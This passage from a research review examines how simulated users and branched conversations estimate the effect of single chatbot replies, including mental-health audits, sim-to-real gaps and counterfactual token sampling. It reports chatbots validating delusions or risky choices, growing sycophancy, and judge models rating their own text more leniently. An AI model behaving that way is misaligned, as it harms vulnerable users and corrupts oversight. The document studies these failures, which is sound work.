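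They used a window of two turns and only three continuations per reply. Suppose one reply leads to success 50 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. With three continuations each, the better reply wins 44 per cent of comparisons, ties 31 per cent and loses 25 per cent. Training can tolerate this noise because it averages over many comparisons (each of their three datasets had more than 2,300 turns). But three continuations give very little evidence about whether a particular reply helped.

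The table compares the original model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, and a version trained on the simulated futures.

| Task | Original | Instructed to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing, similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding, share of solutions that pass | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths, share of answers correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

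These results make the method look somewhat better than it is. The tests used a simulated user similar to the one in training. In the editing task, this user was also prompted to make vague requests early in the conversation, which favors an assistant that asks questions.

The study with real users is stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with one of the three assistants, chosen at random, over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model, and people finished in 10.4 per cent less time than with the original. So choosing replies by their simulated effects produced a better assistant for real people. But the study compared whole assistants, and the trained one could have been better even if many of the simulated effects of individual replies were wrong.

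### Rewriting a chatbot's first serious failure

Many safety tests use simulated users without any branching. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) scored 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1 per cent. These figures measure how often models behave well, but not the effect of any single reply, because no conversation has a counterpart in which only that reply was different.

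SIM-VAIL, described by Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, tests chatbots in mental-health conversations with simulated users. The researchers suspected that ordinary supportive replies can reinforce the thinking behind a user's illness, and that the user and the chatbot then push each other further. They wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with six aims, such as getting approval for something risky. Each profile talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations.

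Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if Claude judged that the chatbot had failed. Judge models then scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores tended to rise as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the nine chatbots, had the lowest average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest.

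To look for causes, Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first reply scoring 7 or more in each conversation and ran two experiments around it. In the first, Claude rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer, and the chatbot answered both versions. In the second, Claude rewrote the concerning reply itself to be safer, and the simulated user and the chatbot continued for five turns from each version. The researchers report 482 pairs of branches in their main figure but 518 eligible conversations in their methods section.

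After the safer reply, the chatbot's next five replies scored 0.41 points lower than on the original branch, a statistically significant difference. Chance recoveries should not explain this, because the original branch was also replayed, with its reply unedited.

The effect is small, considering that the changed reply had scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale. The calmer user message had a much larger effect. Judging by the reported test statistics, it lowered the score of the chatbot's next reply by about 1.7 standard deviations of the paired differences, compared with about 0.4 for the safer chatbot reply. Some of this gap is expected, because the safer reply's effect has to pass through another user message.

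Weilnhammer and colleagues found no significant fading over the five turns (p = 0.28). They estimated that the difference shrank by 0.031 points per turn, but the p-value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.09. Between the first and fifth replies, the difference could therefore have grown by 0.10 points or shrunk by 0.35, most of the effect. This interval is itself uncertain because each pair of branches supplied ten scores, and the statistical model they describe has no term for the conversation the scores came from.

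### What the difference of 0.41 measures

SIM-VAIL measures the chatbot's later behaviour. The experiment supports the claim that a bad reply makes further bad replies somewhat more likely, at least with these simulated users. It doesn't measure whether anyone became more delusional or depressed, and a 0.41-point difference in a judge's score has no known equivalent in symptoms.

The result also doesn't show that the tested chatbot could easily have done better at that moment. Claude wrote the safer reply, and some of the chatbots might never have produced anything like it. In those cases, the result is the effect of substituting a different policy for one turn. The rewrite also introduces Claude's tone and style, which the chatbot may have copied in its later replies. Having Claude reword the original reply without making it safer would show how much of the difference comes from style. Another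 option is to sample the chatbot's own replies until it writes a safer one.

The judge also saw the whole preceding branch when it scored the first reply after the change, and that branch contained a harmful reply in one case and a safe one in the other. "I'm glad you feel sure about this" is more worrying after encouragement to stop taking medication than after advice to call a doctor. Context does affect how harmful a reply is, but the score then mixes a change in the chatbot's words with a change in context. For the five-turn scores, the judge had the full conversation according to the paper's results section, but only each user message and the reply to it according to the methods section. Scoring the same replies with the contexts swapped would separate the two effects.

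Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, wrote the safer replies and scored individual turns. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that judge models scored their own writing 0.9 points lower for concerning behaviour than other judges did. They did not use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a chatbot in the branching experiment, so it never scored its own chatbot replies there, but it could still have favoured replies that imitated the safer ones it had written.

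Finally, the simulated user had instructions to provoke failures while staying in character. After a safer reply, it kept looking for another way to get a bad one. A real person might have calmed down, which would make the safer reply's effect larger and more lasting, or closed the app, which would leave no later replies to score. The size of the effect for ordinary users could be well above or below 0.41.

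In the clinical validation of the judge's scores, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges from the original conversations, giving 488 ratings in all. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange, so the judge agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor would. If the doctors' disagreements are random, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.77 between the judge's scores and the average of many doctors' ratings.

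None of these doctors is known to be a specialist in mental health. Seventeen didn't state a specialty, and the other ten were general practitioners, non-specialists and an anaesthetist. One of the psychiatrists who designed SIM-VAIL also scored a third of the conversations and agreed closely with the judge (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The doctors found most of the simulated users' messages plausible. But the validation used exchanges from the original conversations, not the branches, so nobody has checked whether clinicians would notice the improvement after a rewritten reply.

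### A scripted question or a fresh attempt

*MedFork* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different control for AI systems that diagnose patients. It describes a procedure and works through one invented case, without testing any models. In the case, a simulated patient with a heart attack shares a blood test. The line for troponin, a sign of heart damage, should show 2.4 ng/mL but is too blurred to read. The AI doctor notices the blur, doesn't ask for a clearer copy and settles on the wrong diagnosis.

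The procedure returns to the point just before that mistake. In one set of K continuations, the doctor asks a scripted question requesting a clear copy of the line. In the other set, the doctor model writes a fresh reply of its own. The gain is

Δ = (correct diagnoses after the scripted question ÷ K) − (correct diagnoses after fresh replies ÷ K)

SIM-VAIL's control keeps the bad reply, whereas this one gives the model another chance to avoid the mistake. Suppose the model reaches the right diagnosis 80 per cent of the time if it asks for a clear copy and 20 per cent if it doesn't, and that it asks in half of its fresh attempts. Those attempts then succeed 50 per cent of the time, so a developer would gain 30 points by making the model always ask at that point. With the original mistake as the control, the difference would be 60 points, which is the effect of asking instead of making that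 mistake. In the running example, the corresponding figures were 7 points for the change of policy and 10 for the reply.

Tang and colleagues also limit what the simulated patient can reveal. A separate program holds the clear report and releases it only under a fixed rule, so the language model playing the patient has no access to the hidden number. In some branches the program releases the report on a set turn whatever the doctor says, and in others only after the doctor makes a specific request. Comparing these branches helps distinguish a doctor model that fails to ask for evidence from one that fails to use it.

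### Learning to simulate from logs

Researchers can also train a simulator on recorded interactions instead of instructing a language model to play the other side. Liu and colleagues built such a simulator, called a world model, for the tasks on which they tested importance sampling. It represents each response from the environment, such as a web page, as a list of numbers. After the agent chooses an action, the world model starts from random numbers and gradually refines them into a prediction of the next response. The agent then acts again. A separate part of the model predicts the rewards, and the agent's estimated score is the average total reward over many simulated runs.

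Across six sets of agents, the world model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true rankings, compared with −0.61 for importance sampling and −0.15 for a doubly robust estimator. The world model's six correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.90, but the interval for the lowest ran from −0.91 to 1.00. In the largest set, which had ten versions of an agent, the correlation was 0.81 (interval 0.23 to 1.00).

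A world model could in principle run the branching algorithm by starting from a logged history and trying two different actions. Liu and colleagues tested their world model only on ranking whole agents. It favours simulated responses that suit the agent's likely later actions. This helps with ranking, since removing it lowered the correlation on the shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30 in a single run. But it could distort the estimated effect of a single action, because the page that loads after a click in a real online shop depends on the click and not on what the agent will do next. In a branching experiment, it would resemble the look-ahead bias that Tennenholtz and colleagues describe, in which the agent's future behaviour influences the response to its present action.

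## Tests of simulated users against real people

A simulated user can misrepresent people badly without distorting an estimated effect. In the running example, 35 per cent of real users go ahead after agreement and 25 per cent after a question. Suppose the simulated users in a branching experiment are too eager, and the figures come out at 45 and 35 per cent. Both are 10 points too high, but the difference is still 10 points. If the simulated users are too eager only after agreement, the figures are 45 and 25 per cent, and the estimated effect is twice the true one. In general,

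error in the effect = (error after reply a) − (error after reply a′)

Simulated users can also match the real average over the two branches but miss the difference between them. This happens if the real average is 30 per cent and the simulated users go ahead 30 per cent of the time after either reply.

Resembling people is therefore a separate ability from reacting to a changed reply as people do, and most published comparisons test only the resemblance. For instance, the doctors who found SIM-VAIL's simulated messages plausible were judging the text, not whether the simulated users would react to a different reply as real people would.

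### How closely simulated users resemble people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators as customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, using the same customer-service agent for both. The simulated customers were too cooperative. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short and 49 per cent were polite, compared with 29 and 15 per cent of people's. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Language models also rated the service too positively. GPT-5.1's overall scores were higher than people's by 18 per cent of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

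Simulators also miss much of the variety in human behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. The researchers measured how differently real and simulated conversations were spread over the clusters, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

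| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users compared with other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Closest simulator | 0.246 | 0.411 |
| Median of the 24 simulators | about 0.41 | about 0.58 |

The simulator whose writing was closest to that of real users had been trained on conversations that overlapped with the test, and the next best scored 0.466. Some of the gap may also come from the assistants, since the simulated users talked to a recent Qwen model, while the real users, from WildChat, talked to various OpenAI models. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares simulations with 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains and similarly finds that simulated users rarely cause the misunderstandings and other friction that real users do.

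Better prompts can make simulated users only somewhat more realistic. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer's *AutoSim* (2026) simulates people using a conversational search engine. A prompted model wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The researchers trained a classifier to tell simulated users from real ones and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored at least 0.85 with every prompt, but 0.45 when the simulator was trained on real messages.

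This changed the simulation's results. Where real users' searches returned little of use, the prompted simulator overstated search quality by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. Instructing it to write short messages reduced the error only to 0.087, so most of the error came from the content of its requests rather than their length. The trained simulator's error was 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero.

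*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer trained simulator, UserLM-2.0. A conversation counted as valid if the simulated user conveyed at least 80 per cent of its assigned goals, ended the conversation properly, avoided basic errors and passed as human on at least one of three detectors of AI-generated text. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent for the best earlier simulator. None of these criteria measures how the user's reaction would change if the assistant had replied differently.

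### Why simulators can still rank assistants

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents and then rated the assistants. GPT-4o played the same users, and a language model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. Giving GPT-4o a detailed profile of each user raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing.

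These correlations are across 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and problem difficulty or document type. Some of the agreement could therefore come from harder problems getting lower ratings, whichever assistant was helping.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four versions of Meta's Llama model and rank them. GPT-4o then did the same while playing each participant. The simulated rankings put the four versions in the same order of popularity as the human ones, with a correlation of 0.98. But the simulated participants picked their real counterparts' favourites only 32.3 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. The real participants were more consistent with themselves, ranking their highest-rated version first 68.8 per cent of the time.

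One of the simulator's biases shows how both results are possible. It ranked the version listed first as the best in 44.9 per cent of trials and the version listed last in only 7.2 per cent. This made many individual judgements wrong, but Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so the bias affected each version about equally over nearly 2,000 trials.

A simulation can also rank assistants correctly when its numbers are far off. Suppose that 25, 30 and 35 per cent of real users go ahead after talking to three different assistants, and the simulated figures are 35, 45 and 55 per cent. The simulation ranks the assistants correctly but doubles every difference between them. The inflated success rates that Zhou and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the high correlations that Dou and colleagues found.

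AutoSim's simulator ranked search systems much as human assessors did, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.91, because it was good at judging whether a passage was relevant. The ranking did not depend on realistic behaviour. Estimating the effect of one reply is harder than ranking systems because the size of the difference matters, and changing one reply usually has a smaller effect than replacing the whole assistant.

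### Realistic answers with inaccurate effects

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether more realistic simulated answers give more accurate estimates of treatment effects. They used a randomised experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Three language models predicted each person's beliefs, support for policies and environmental actions from a profile of that person.

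On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, about the same as regression models fitted to human data (23 to 24). Their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the correlation between the error in predicting individual answers and the error in estimating effects was only 0.10.

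Making the simulated answers more realistic sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate. Showing the models answers from similar real people gave the smallest errors for individuals, but it increased the error in the estimated effects in 8 of 9 comparisons. For environmental actions, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Asking the models to reason through a psychological theory made the answers little more realistic but reduced the error in the estimated effects in 8 of 9 comparisons.

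The models also exaggerated the link between attitudes and behaviour. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among people and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's predictions. A simulated user who sounds persuaded to resign may therefore be more likely to do so than a real person would be. The experiment shows that realistic answers are not enough to validate a simulated user, but it used survey answers and small, older models, so the errors may differ in size in conversations with current models.

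### Reactions to a challenge or a sales pitch

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) is the closest test in conversations. Huang selected WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, then gave the same histories to five simulators. A judge model counted how often the next message pushed back against the assistant.

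| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

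Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back far more often than real users did, but the difference between its two rates was closer to the difference for real users than GPT-6 Luna's was. The Claude figures come from only about 200 conversations, in which real users' two rates differed by about 12 points.

GPT-6 Luna's objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. It pushed back after 58 per cent of the endorsements that a judge model considered mistaken and 16 per cent of those the judge considered correct. Real users pushed back after 12 and 7 per cent, respectively. In some conversations, GPT-6 Luna corrected a claim that its own character had made. It is hard to predict how such a simulator would react to the question "What will you live on?", which is neither correct nor incorrect.

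GPT-6 Luna also responded to challenges by saying that the assistant had misread its request. In about half of a sample of 40 such messages, it was actually insisting on its original point. Counting that share as pushback reduces its shortfall from 12 points to about 5. Showing it how real users had reacted to similar replies made no clear difference.

Huang's 12-point difference among real users isn't a causal effect, because nobody randomised the assistant's stance and its challenges followed different conversation histories from its endorsements. A simulator could reproduce the difference by using earlier messages to identify argumentative users, even if the assistant's reply had no effect on the simulator's output.

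Simulated users make a different error in sales conversations. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared real and simulated next messages in a sample drawn from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. After a sales pitch, 75 per cent of simulated customers seemed to be weighing up a purchase, compared with 45 per cent of real ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 5 and 4 per cent. The gap between the two approaches was therefore about 70 points with simulated customers and 42 with real ones. The agent chose when to pitch, so neither gap is a causal effect, but a simulator with this bias could make pushy replies look more persuasive than they are.

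Simulation can also distort the assistant's later replies. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the model tended to become more sycophantic after real users did, but with simulated users it tended to become less so. The simulated board-game players that Li, Bianchi and colleagues abandoned had a similar problem.

### When the ending leaks into the simulation

Chen's main finding is that the simulator overstated interest more for customers who never bought anything than for those who did. On a five-step scale from resisting to deciding, it made eventual non-buyers 0.40 steps too interested, compared with 0.09 steps for eventual buyers. Chen concludes that simulators fail specifically with people who leave without buying.

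Part of that contrast would appear even with a perfect simulator. Suppose that, after some history, half of customers write "no thanks" and never buy, and half ask about the price and do buy. A perfect simulator given only that history will write each message half the time. On average, its messages will show more interest than the non-buyers' real messages and less than the buyers', because the real messages already reveal the outcome.

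When Chen told the simulator it could lose interest, its errors became +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers. Chen says this merely moved the error from one group to the other, but we would also expect roughly this pattern from a good simulator. The original version's errors were positive in both groups, which is better evidence of a real bias.

Telling the simulator how each conversation ended would remove the contrast but create a worse problem, the look-ahead bias that Tennenholtz and colleagues describe. Let z be a label based on the whole conversation, such as "went ahead", and let r be the user's next message. A simulator trained on labelled logs from an old assistant learns

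P_old(r | h, z) = P(r | h) × P_old(z | h, r) ÷ P_old(z | h)

P(r | h) describes how real users respond to the history. The other two terms are the probabilities of the ending with and without knowing the next message. Both depend on what the old assistant would have said later, but the simulator keeps using them after a new assistant takes over.

The committed users in the running example show what goes wrong. The old assistant agreed with 90 per cent of them, so the share who went ahead was

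0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 40% = 49%

If the simulated users follow labels assigned at this rate, 49 per cent will go ahead on both branches and the 10-point effect disappears, as in the earlier shopping example. The researcher could instead ignore the labels when scoring and predict each user's decision from how firm the next message is. The labels would still influence that message, and the estimated effect would be 8.4 points.

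A personality description can have the same defect. Tennenholtz and colleagues give the example of "easily frustrated", a label users might get only because the old assistant was unhelpful. Dou and colleagues took their profiles from finished conversations, including how well each student understood the maths. Because a good tutor improves that understanding, the profiles may have revealed how well the assistant had done, which could have inflated the correlations. In maths, though, the most helpful profile details were about how students interacted with the tutor, such as the length of their messages.

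The errors can also compound from turn to turn. Tennenholtz and colleagues measured how much the total length of users' messages varied between conversations. When simulated users were given a fixed description taken from the whole conversation, the variance was 1.8 times that of real users in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in conversations of six or more turns. When the description was updated at each turn from the conversation so far, and training included the assistant's instructions, the ratio stayed between 0.99 and 1.07.

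Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest that evaluators who want a particular kind of user specify a starting mood and a rule for how it changes in response to the assistant. This avoids fixing the conversation's ending in advance, but the rule largely determines the simulated effect of changing a reply. A researcher who invents the rule therefore assumes much of the result, and needs evidence of how real people's moods change.

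### Simulated users who change between branches

Even without any information about the ending, the simulated user may differ between the two branches. A language model fills in whatever its description of the user leaves out, and the assistant's reply can affect what it fills in. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man talking to one of two health coaches. If the coach is technical, the model may start writing as a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks in general terms, as someone less active. A difference in satisfaction between the two conversations could then be due to the different users rather than the different coaches.

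Lin and colleagues check for this with negative controls, questions about things the reply could not have changed, such as the user's race. They compare the answers on the two branches using

difference = ½ × Σ_z |P(z | a) − P(z | a′)|

where z runs over the possible answers. Suppose 40 per cent of simulated users say they have small children after agreement and 60 per cent after a question, a difference of 0.2. In the earlier variation of the running example, committed users who mentioned children were 25 points less likely to act than the others, whatever the assistant said. The shift between branches would then create a false effect of 0.2 × 25 = 5 points.

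The measure is rarely exactly zero, because small samples differ by chance. Researchers can estimate the size of these chance differences by comparing two batches of branches that start from the same reply.

As a partial remedy, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users on both branches about a trait missing from their description, picked one of the answers at random, and added it to the description used for both. This reduced the bias when the trait was relevant to the reply and the outcome. Adding less relevant traits had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased the bias. Branching late in a long conversation should also help, since the model has more history to draw on and less to invent.

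### The test that is still missing

No published study appears to have compared a simulator's estimate of a one-turn effect with the result of randomising the same replies among real people. Li and Ji had randomised results but did not study conversations. Huang used real conversations without randomisation. *ConvApparel* (2026) proposes checking whether simulated shoppers become more frustrated when a bad assistant replaces a good one, as real shoppers do, but this changes the whole assistant rather than a single reply. Huang calls for a randomised test, which could work as follows.

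1. Real users talk to the assistant until they reach a suitable turn. The system saves the full history and sends one of two replies at random.
2. The researchers record each user's next message, whether the user leaves, and what the user does later.
3. They run simulated branches from the same histories with both replies, describing each user only from what came before the split. The same policy writes the AI's later replies in the trial and the simulation.
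4. They publish the simulator's estimate before looking at the trial's results, then subtract the real effect from it.

With enough simulated branches, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human trial. By the sample-size formula for trials, about 325 people per reply would usually be enough to detect the error in a simulator that estimates a 20-point effect when the true effect is 10 points. Measuring the simulator's error to within 3 points would take about 1,800 people per reply. The test should also cover several pairs of replies, including some whose two replies have the same effect on people, because a simulator could match one effect by luck.

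Researchers could begin with existing data, such as De Freitas and colleagues' trial of a companion app's answers to "goodbye". If the saved conversations are available, simulated users could continue from the same farewells. This would be a demanding test, because simulators tend not to end conversations. Huang allowed them not to reply, but they rarely did so.

Passing such tests would support using a simulator for replies and users similar to those tested. It would give weaker support for using one to study replies that encourage self-harm or confirm a delusion, because no trial can ethically send people those replies to check the simulator's predictions.

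## Attributing one person's harm to one reply

A family whose relative came to harm after talking to a chatbot will want to know whether a different reply would have prevented it. Even a randomised trial can't answer that question, because it measures an average effect and doesn't show whose decision the reply changed.

It can, however, limit the possible answers. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity (PN) as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without the exposure, among people who had both. For a user who went ahead with a drastic decision after the assistant agreed,

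PN = P(would not have acted after a question | heard agreement and acted)

### What a trial can establish about one person

Of 100 committed users in the running example, 50 act if the assistant agrees with all of them, and 40 act if it questions them all. Many mixtures of people would produce those figures, and the table shows the two extremes.

| Type of committed user | Reply changes as few people as possible | Reply changes as many as possible |
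|---|---|---|
| Acts after either reply | 40 | 0 |
| Acts only after agreement | 10 | 50 |
| Acts only after a question | 0 | 40 |
| Acts after neither | 50 | 10 |

In the middle column, agreement was necessary for 10 of the 50 users who act after hearing it, so PN is 20 per cent. In the right-hand column it was necessary for all 50. A trial would give the same results in both cases, however many people took part. In general, when replies are random, Tian and Pearl prove that

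1 − P(Y | question) ÷ P(Y | agree) ≤ PN ≤ the smaller of 1 and P(no Y | question) ÷ P(Y | agree)

Among undecided users, 20 per cent act after the AI agrees and 10 per cent act after it asks a question, so the probability of necessity (PN) lies between 50 and 100 per cent. Agreement raises the chance of acting by 10 percentage points in both groups, but the lower bound is much higher for undecided users because agreement doubles their chance of acting.

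A lower bound of 50 per cent matters in law. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an exposure to more than double the risk before holding someone responsible, and that this is a conservative reading of "more probable than not". Doubling the risk guarantees a PN of at least 50 per cent, but PN can also be that high when the increase is smaller, and for a committed user it could still be 90 per cent.

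The bounds also depend on how finely the researcher groups people. Suppose half the committed users have savings and act 60 per cent of the time after either reply. The other half have no savings and act 40 per cent of the time after agreement and 20 per cent after a question. The averages are still 50 and 40 per cent, but the lower bound is 0 for users with savings and 50 per cent for those without. Each side in a lawsuit could therefore choose the grouping that favours its case.

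Data on what people choose for themselves can sometimes narrow the bounds. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a man who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, which gives a lower bound on PN of 12.5 per cent. Outside the trial, half of patients choose the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of them die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who avoid it. Those who avoid the drug and die therefore make up 14 in 1,000 of all patients, which equals the death rate when nobody takes it. This means that nobody who would choose the drug would die without it, so the drug was necessary for every death among those who chose it, and PN is 100 per cent.

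Tian and Pearl invented these numbers to illustrate the point, but similar reasoning could apply to users who choose a flattering assistant for themselves. The reasoning adds nothing when the model selects the reply at random given the history, because the users who get each reply are then alike. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes another way to narrow the bounds, using partial knowledge of what causes what.

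### Would anyone act only after a question?

The lower bound is exact if no user would act only after a question. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". Under it, PN is 20 per cent for the committed user and 50 per cent for the undecided one. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) points out that PN is then at least 50 per cent if and only if the exposure at least doubles the risk.

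The assumption is more plausible for a poison than for advice. Asking "Have you worked out what you would live on?" might lead one user to draw up a budget and resign with more confidence, and another to resign out of defiance. If 5 of the 100 committed users would resign only after the question, 15 must resign only after agreement for the effect to stay at 10 points, and PN rises to 30 per cent. A trial can't show how many such users there are.

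Asking the person doesn't settle whether the reply caused the harm either. When Sharma and colleagues used a language model to look for harm in Claude conversations, they told it to count a causal link only if the user connected an action to something the AI had said. This is a sensible rule for coding transcripts, since it keeps the model from inferring links the user didn't state. But the user hasn't experienced what would have followed a different reply, and may be wrong about what they would have done.

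### Giving both branches the same luck

The model's side of the conversation is easier to rerun. An unedited-replay control averages out the luck in the model's choice of words. Researchers can also hold that luck fixed, so that the model makes the same random draws on both branches. The usual method is the Gumbel-max construction, which Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed for this kind of question. For each possible token t, the computer draws a random number uₜ between 0 and 1 and calculates

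gₜ = −log(−log uₜ)

It then picks the token with the highest value of log pₜ + gₜ, where pₜ is the token's probability. Each token is chosen with exactly its own probability. To see what the model would have written after a different reply, we keep the same noise gₜ and substitute the new probabilities. The table does this for the first word of the assistant's tenth reply.

| First word | Noise | Probability after agreement | Total | Probability after a question | Total |
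|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great" | 0.5 | 0.6 | **−0.01** | 0.4 | −0.42 |
| "How" | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.50 | 0.5 | **0.01** |
| "Maybe" | 0.2 | 0.1 | −2.10 | 0.1 | −2.10 |

The model writes "Great" on one branch and "How" on the other. Oberst and Sontag prove that the construction has a property they call counterfactual stability, which means that another word can replace the original only if that word's probability has risen by a larger factor than the original word's (or fallen by a smaller one).

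Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, applied this to text by saving the state of the random-number generator at each token so they could reuse the same noise. In one example, they took a model's sad story about a Captain Lyra, changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence, and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed the same for longer but still ended differently, with Maeve reunited with a lost love. Across 2,000 prompts and two small models, text generated with the original noise was closer to the original on average than text generated with fresh noise. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to draw noise consistent with the observed text when nobody saved the original noise, although this gives a range of possibilities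 and not the actual draws.

Shared noise also makes averages cheaper to estimate. If S and S′ are the scores on the two branches,

Var(S − S′) = Var(S) + Var(S′) − 2 Cov(S, S′)

so the difference is less noisy when the same luck tends to help or hurt both. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, needed up to 75 per cent fewer samples to compare models this way. The average difference stays the same because shared noise changes only which outputs are paired with each other. If a judge compares the two outputs side by side, however, the pairing can change the result, and even the ranking of more than two models. Anyone who shares noise between branches should therefore score each branch separately.

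### Different ways to share luck give different answers

There are many ways to use the same random numbers on both branches, called couplings, and they can give different results for the same person. For example, each committed user might have a hidden number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and act after agreement if u is below 0.5. Under one rule, users act after a question if u is below 0.4, and under another, they do so if u is above 0.6. Both rules match the trial, in which 50 per cent acted after agreement and 40 per cent after a question. But among the users who acted after agreement, the agreement was necessary for 20 per cent under the first rule and for all of them under the second.

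For a yes-or-no outcome, the Gumbel-max construction always gives the lower figure, because counterfactual stability then implies monotonicity. A researcher who used it to simulate users would find a PN of 20 per cent for the committed user, but would have assumed that answer by choosing the method. With more than two outcomes, it can give a number that looks precise but has little support. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives a small example in which the Gumbel-max answer is 65 per cent, while models that fit the same data allow anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Adding two assumptions that the paper treats as reasonable changes the answer to 60 per cent.

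If a company saved the random noise its sampling software used, it can work out what the model itself would have written after a different reply. The standard sampler in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, is a Gumbel-max sampler, according to Corvelo Benz and colleagues. Another sampler with identical probabilities might have produced different text, so the result is a fragile basis for blame.

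Nobody records the noise behind a person's next message, which depends on mood, memory, who walked into the room and much else. After reading one reply, the person also can't return to their earlier state and read a different one. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that infers the noise that would have led a language model to produce a student's actual writing, then reuses it to generate an altered version. The result can resemble the student's work, but the noise comes from the model. Doing the same with a user's messages would show how a model imitating that user might have reacted.

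Simulated alternatives can also be badly wrong for reasons unrelated to the coupling. Oberst and Sontag tested their method on simulated sepsis patients, using a treatment policy that was worse than the doctors'. About 10 per cent of the patients died but, according to the method, would probably have lived under the new policy. The underlying model had no data on blood sugar, so it predicted that stopping treatment was safe when it was not. Oberst and Sontag recommend the method for choosing cases for experts to review, which is a more modest use than deciding who was responsible for a death.

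### Luck that carries over into later steps

For software agents, where no person needs to be rerun, two recent papers use repeated runs to find the step responsible for a failure. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, keeps everything before a chosen step, has the agent redo that step, and lets it continue. Repeating this many times shows how often the failure would still have happened. But the later steps also vary by chance, so redoing an irrelevant early step can seem to prevent the failure when the agent happens to make a better decision later. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which redoing the decision makes a statistically clear difference, the point after which the run could no longer be rescued.

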